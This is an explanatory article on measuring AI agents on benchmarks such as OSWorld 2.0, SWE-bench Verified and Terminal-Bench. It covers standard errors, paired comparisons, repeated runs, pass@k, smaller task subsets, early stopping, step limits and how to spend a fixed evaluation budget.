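A benchmark's tasks are a sample of all the similar tasks its builders could have written. If an agent passes a share $p$ of $n$ tasks, the standard error of its score is approximately

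$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is the typical distance between the agent's score and the one it would get on a very large set of similar tasks. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to use standard error formulas when evaluating language models.

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 20.6% on the 108 tasks of OSWorld 2.0, with a standard error of 3.9 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 28%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 18.2%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. If the two scores were independent, their difference would have a standard error of $\sqrt{3.9^2+3.7^2}$, or 5.4 points. Opus 4.8 leads by 2.4 points, so one run of each model isn't enough to tell which is better. *Qwen-CUA* later reported 21.2% for its largest model, less than one task ahead of Opus 4.8.

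Even these intervals may be too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual formula understates uncertainty when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred tasks.

#### Comparing agents on the same tasks

Two agents' scores are not really independent if both attempted the same tasks. When a benchmark happens to contain many hard tasks, both scores fall and the difference between them hardly changes. Only the tasks that exactly one agent passes affect the difference. If agent A alone passes $b$ tasks and agent B alone passes $c$, A's lead is $(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of

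$$SE_{A-B} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose A passes 22 of 108 tasks and B passes 20, with 16 in common. Then A alone passes 6 ($b$), B alone passes 4 ($c$), and the standard error of the difference is 2.9 points. If they had only four in common, about as many as chance would produce, the standard error would be 5.4 points. A's lead of 1.9 points is inconclusive in both cases, but with 16 in common, the paired comparison could detect a much smaller real difference.

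This calculation requires the result of every task, which many leaderboards don't publish. Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found a rule of thumb for such cases. The standard error of the difference between two models' scores is usually close to that of a single score. On OSWorld 2.0, a model near 20% would therefore need a lead of about 7.6 points, or eight tasks, to make chance an unlikely explanation.

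### What repeated attempts add

Some of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and some from the agent, which may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. If the agent passes task $i$ with probability $p_i$, and $\bar p$ is the average, the variance in the first formula splits into two parts:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2}_{\text{choice of tasks}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{variation between attempts}}$$

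An agent that always passes the same 22 tasks and always fails the others gets the same score every time, so repeating the test adds no information. An agent with a 20% chance of passing each task has about the same standard error, but all of it comes from variation between attempts, so averaging several runs reduces it.

Real agents fall between these extremes. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 rollouts on SWE-bench Verified by running each combination of three models, two scaffolds and two randomness settings ten times. The gap between a combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points.

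Setting the models' randomness to zero didn't remove the variation, because small numerical differences in the serving software can still change a word. In one Django task, two runs began with the same 93 tokens before one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place. The other searched a whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

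One of the agents, Devstral-2 with a minimal scaffold, averaged 63.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. The standard error for a single run at that score is 2.2 points, so variation between runs accounts for only about a quarter of the variance. Even with unlimited runs, the standard error would still be about 1.9 points.

Repeated attempts help much more when comparing two similar agents, because most of the variation from the choice of tasks cancels out. Wang compares two versions of one model, trained differently, on SWE-bench Verified. The choice of tasks contributed about a sixth as much to the standard error of the difference as the variation between attempts did.

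Small improvements still take many runs to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that if scores have a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, a tester needs 2 runs per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point improvement, 9 for 2 points and 36 for 1 point. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists a cost of $760 for one pass of GPT-5.5 over SWE-bench Verified. At that price, 36 runs would cost about $27,000 per agent. The strongest models now pass nearly every task in that benchmark, so their scores probably vary less than those of the models Bjarnason and colleagues studied.

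#### At least once, or every time

Repeated attempts can also answer questions that a single run can't. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. If an agent passes a task $c$ times in $m$ attempts, the estimates for that task are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

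and the benchmark reports the average over all tasks. For a task that the agent passes in five of ten attempts, pass@5 is 99.6% and pass^5 is 0.4%.

In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, the model DeepSWE-preview passed 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. It passed 52.9% of them at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5). If it had the same 34.4% chance of passing each task, these figures would have been about 88% and 0.5%. It must therefore pass some tasks almost every time and others almost never.

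Pass@k is useful when someone can tell which attempt worked, for example by running tests. Pass^k matters more for an agent that issues refunds without supervision. Reporting only the best attempt can hide an agent's unreliability. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Claude Opus model and a Qwen model had the same best score of 0.80 on an expense task, but the Qwen model could not reach it reliably.

### Testing on fewer tasks

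Tasks that nearly every agent passes or nearly every agent fails are of little use for comparing agents. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) tested whether a leaderboard could leave such tasks out. The study covers Terminal-Bench 2.0 and seven benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations in total.

Ndzomga proposes keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents passed. This rule comes from item response theory, a method for analysing exams. How much information a task gives about an agent's ability is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's chance of passing, so it is highest when that chance is 50%.

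| Benchmark | Tasks | Tasks kept | Rank correlation with new scaffolds | Median cost of a full run | Median saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 39 | 0.98 | Not available | Not available |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | 82 | 0.93 | $140 | $70 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 21 | 0.90 | $163 | $95 |
| USACO (programming contests) | 307 | 93 | Not available | $56 | $39 |
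| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | 28 | 0.96 | $22 | $10 |
| CoreBench Hard (reproducing research) | 45 | 15 | 0.91 | $66 | $44 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 95 | 0.91 | $276 | $189 |
| SciCode (scientific code) | 65 | 4 | Too few tasks | $67 | Not available |

Testing one agent on the seven benchmarks that have cost data costs about $800 at median prices. The rule removes 44% to 70% of each benchmark's tasks and saves about $447 per agent. This estimate assumes that every task costs the same. The actual savings could be larger because the rule drops the hardest tasks, on which agents often spend the most steps.

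#### Rankings survive better than scores

For each check, Ndzomga chose the tasks using the results of agents other than those under test. In some checks, the agents under test used a scaffold that none of the other agents had used. In others, they were newer than all the other agents.

The rankings stayed close to those from the full benchmarks. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the average rank correlation (1 means an identical order) was between 0.90 and 0.96 in every kind of check. Even with new scaffolds, about 90% of pairs of agents were in the right order.

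Predictions of the agents' full scores were much less reliable. Ndzomga measured them with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every agent the average score. $R^2$ was 0.90 when one agent at a time was new, but 0.65 with new scaffolds. On Online Mind2Web it was below 0, although the rank correlation stayed above 0.90. A new scaffold might help with medium tasks but not with the hardest ones. The subset would then overestimate the full score of every agent that uses the scaffold, but still rank those agents in the same order.

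These results make a good case for using subsets to rank agents roughly, but a weaker one for using them to choose between the top agents. The 10% of pairs in the wrong order are probably mostly agents with similar scores, which are the hardest to choose between. The correlations are also somewhat inflated because the same rollouts count towards both the subset score and the full score. The two rankings would differ more with separate rollouts for each score.

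The choice of tasks also matters less on a large leaderboard. For Terminal-Bench, with 101 agents and five attempts per task, random subsets of the same size preserved the ranking as well as Ndzomga's rule did. On the smaller benchmarks, a random subset could preserve the ranking poorly. For SWE-bench Verified Mini, the rank correlation ranged from 0.70 to 0.98, depending on which tasks were drawn. Choosing only the hardest tasks was worst overall, because most agents failed all of them.

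#### When the subset gets old

A subset of tasks chosen with old models can hide progress by new ones. Suppose the subset contains only tasks that half of last year's agents passed, and this year's agents pass almost all of them. Every new agent then scores near 100%. The tasks that could still separate the new agents are the ones last year's agents failed, which the subset leaves out.

Ndzomga's Terminal-Bench data cover only the three and a half months after the benchmark's launch, and the selected tasks became less suitable even in that time. Ndzomga recommends occasional full runs, especially after a large jump in capability. A new benchmark needs full results from five to ten agents before the method works at all, and closer to fifteen before it is stable.

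Other ways of choosing tasks have similar limits. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) chose 40 tasks whose results best matched the full benchmark. The subset's score differed from the full score by 2.3 points on average, compared with 3.7 for random subsets, but the largest error was 9.8 points. *cua-speedrun* (2026) looked for a small set of desktop tasks that preserves the ranking of agents, and checked it by leaving out one agent at a time. This is a sensible test for another agent of the same generation, but it can't show whether the set will work for much stronger ones.

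### Fixed small sets

Many researchers use a ready-made small set of tasks. SWE-bench Lite has 300, which its maintainers say they selected to cover the original benchmark's range of difficulty. SWE-bench Verified Mini has 50. *SWE-Replay* (2026) reports that these 50 have about the same distribution of difficulty as the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and take up 5 GB of storage instead of 130 GB.

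Scores from a set of 50 tasks are imprecise even if the tasks have a similar distribution of difficulty to the full set. At a score of 54%, the standard error is 7 points, compared with 2.2 for the full 500 tasks. Four entries in Kapoor and colleagues' results for Mini are tied at 54.0%, including a low-effort o4-mini run that cost $259 and a Claude Opus 4.1 run that cost $1,790. The tie is weak evidence that the cheaper model was as good, since either one's true score could easily be 10 points higher or lower.

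Small sets can also be narrow. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) follows earlier work in using 50 Verified tasks, 25 from Django and 25 from Sphinx. An agent that improves on this set may have become better at fixing bugs in general or only at working with these two projects.

### When more tasks don't help

Adding tasks makes a score more precise, but it can't tell a tester whether a model would still lead with another scaffold. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) calculated how much this matters, mainly using the results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They define the reliability of a ranking of models as

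$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{IM}^2}{n_i}+\dfrac{\sigma_{MA}^2}{n_a}+\dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_i n_a}}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of tasks, $n_a$ is the number of scaffolds, and $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance from consistent differences between models. $\sigma_{IM}^2$ comes from some models suiting particular tasks better than others do, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ from some models suiting particular scaffolds better, and $\sigma_e^2$ from everything else. Adding tasks shrinks two of the terms in the denominator but doesn't change $\sigma_{MA}^2/n_a$.

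Rankings of complete agents had a reliability of at least 0.94 on all nine benchmarks. Rankings of models alone had a reliability between 0.15 and 0.84, and even an infinite number of tasks would have raised it by at most 0.10.

Hardy and colleagues had only two or three scaffolds per benchmark, so their estimates are rough. Some of those scaffolds were also poorly suited to the task. On Mini, for example, low-effort o4-mini scored 54% with SWE-agent but 6% with a general-purpose scaffold. Liu and Han found much smaller differences between newer scaffolds, so the problem may now be less severe.

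Spreading the tasks over several benchmarks helps when comparing models on many kinds of work. Hardy and colleagues project that, for the same number of tasks, reliability would rise from 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with nine. Running about 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 and cost $8,144 for the whole leaderboard, compared with $47,000 for running all the tasks. But 14 tasks are far too few to measure how good a model is at any one kind of work.

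### Stopping rollouts early

Testers can also save money by ending a rollout once its result is clear. In one example from Shi and colleagues, an agent fixed a bug at step 23 and then spent another 22 steps testing code that already worked.

EarlyEval uses two small statistical models trained on other agents' finished rollouts. After each step of a new rollout, one model estimates the chance that the agent will pass, and the other the chance that it will fail. When either estimate reaches a chosen threshold, EarlyEval stops the rollout and records the predicted result.

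On SWE-bench Verified, EarlyEval with a 95% threshold stopped about 35% of rollouts early and predicted 95% of those results correctly. This saved 26% of steps and changed each agent's score by 1.1 points on average. A 75% threshold saved 63% of steps, but the average error grew to 4.1 points, which is larger than many of the differences testers want to measure.

The errors affect some agents more than others. On Terminal-Bench, the predictions of success were unreliable, so Shi and colleagues used only the predictions of failure to rank agents. Stopping a rollout as a failure can lower a score but never raise it. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 4.6 points with the scaffold OpenHands and 1.2 with Claude Code, so early stopping alone could make one scaffold look better than the other. Agents that recover from a bad start lose the most points. A new model may be especially good at recovering, but EarlyEval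 has learned only from older agents that usually failed in the same position.

People who use agents can save more if they accept losing some successes. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) predicts failure from a model's internal activity, which requires access to the model itself. In its best results, on a text-based crafting game, it saved 60% of the generated tokens while keeping 90% of the successes. If used to measure agents, it would report a true score of 50% as 45%. *StopLoss* (2026) trained a similar monitor for coding agents, using only rollouts by GPT models, and warns that it may not work as well for Claude.

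### Lower step limits

The simplest way to stop rollouts early is to lower the step limit, which often seems to have little effect on scores. *OSWorld-Science* (2026) gave agents up to 100 steps for tasks in a program for analysing microscope images. Claude Opus 5 averaged 57% on rollouts that ended within 20 steps, but only 3% on those that used all 100. Claude Sonnet 5 used all 100 steps in 60% of its rollouts and also averaged 3% on those.

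A limit of 50 steps could still have lowered scores. At its highest effort setting, Opus 5 solved two tasks that it had failed at a lower setting, and these took 73 and 79 steps. Allowing more than 100 steps might also help, despite the low scores at 100, since some agents may have been close to finishing.

A step limit mainly penalizes agents that work in many small steps. In one set-up in *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash reached a 100-step limit on 148 tasks, GPT-5.4 on 29 and Claude Opus 5.5 on none. With an interface that let it work in fewer steps, Gemini reached the limit on 93 tasks. Its score rose by 12.9 points, mostly from tasks where it had previously run out of steps.

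An agent may take few steps because it works efficiently or because it gives up early. *HealthAdminBench* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro took the fewest steps because it tended to give up when it struggled, while GPT-5.4 took few because it often performed several actions in one step. Lowering the step limit would save little with either model and would mostly affect agents that keep trying.

The choice of step limit can change how agents rank. *SceneActBench* (2026), a test of agents in 3D scenes, scored saved states from the same rollouts as if the limit had been between 10 and 150 steps. Scores rose by 12 to 28 points over that range, and the order of the agents changed. This method shows the effect of many limits from one rollout, but it can mislead if agents know their limit, because they might have worked differently with fewer steps.

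### How to spend a fixed budget

The table compares three ways to spend $3,630, enough for 108 rollouts by Claude Opus 4.7 on OSWorld 2.0 at $33.60 each. The calculations assume that the agent passes 18.2% of the tasks and that half of the variance comes from the choice of tasks, which is close to what Bjarnason and colleagues' data imply for several agents. They also assume that doubling the step limit doubles the price, which would happen only if most rollouts used the extra steps.

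| Plan | Rollouts | Standard error | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| More tasks | 108 tasks, once each | 3.7 points | How much work of this kind can the agent do? |
| More attempts | 36 tasks, three times each | 5.3 points | How reliably does it repeat a success? |
| More steps | 54 tasks, once each, with twice the limit | 5.3 points | How much could it do with more room? |

Adding a new task always improves the precision of an overall score more than repeating an old one. But OSWorld 2.0 has only 108 tasks, so a tester with twice the money would have to run each one twice. This would reduce the standard error from 3.7 to 3.2 points, and further repeats could never bring it below 2.6. When comparing two similar versions of the same agent, running 36 tasks three times each would be nearly as precise as running 108 tasks once, because the choice of tasks affects the difference between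 their scores much less than it affects a single score.

Before paying for a higher step limit, the tester should check how many rollouts ran out of steps. GPT-5.5's rollouts rarely ran out on OSWorld 2.0, so doubling its limit would have wasted money. For an agent that often runs out, the tester could continue those rollouts from their saved states. Restarting them with a higher limit would also give the agent a second chance at tasks it had failed, so some of the improvement would be luck.
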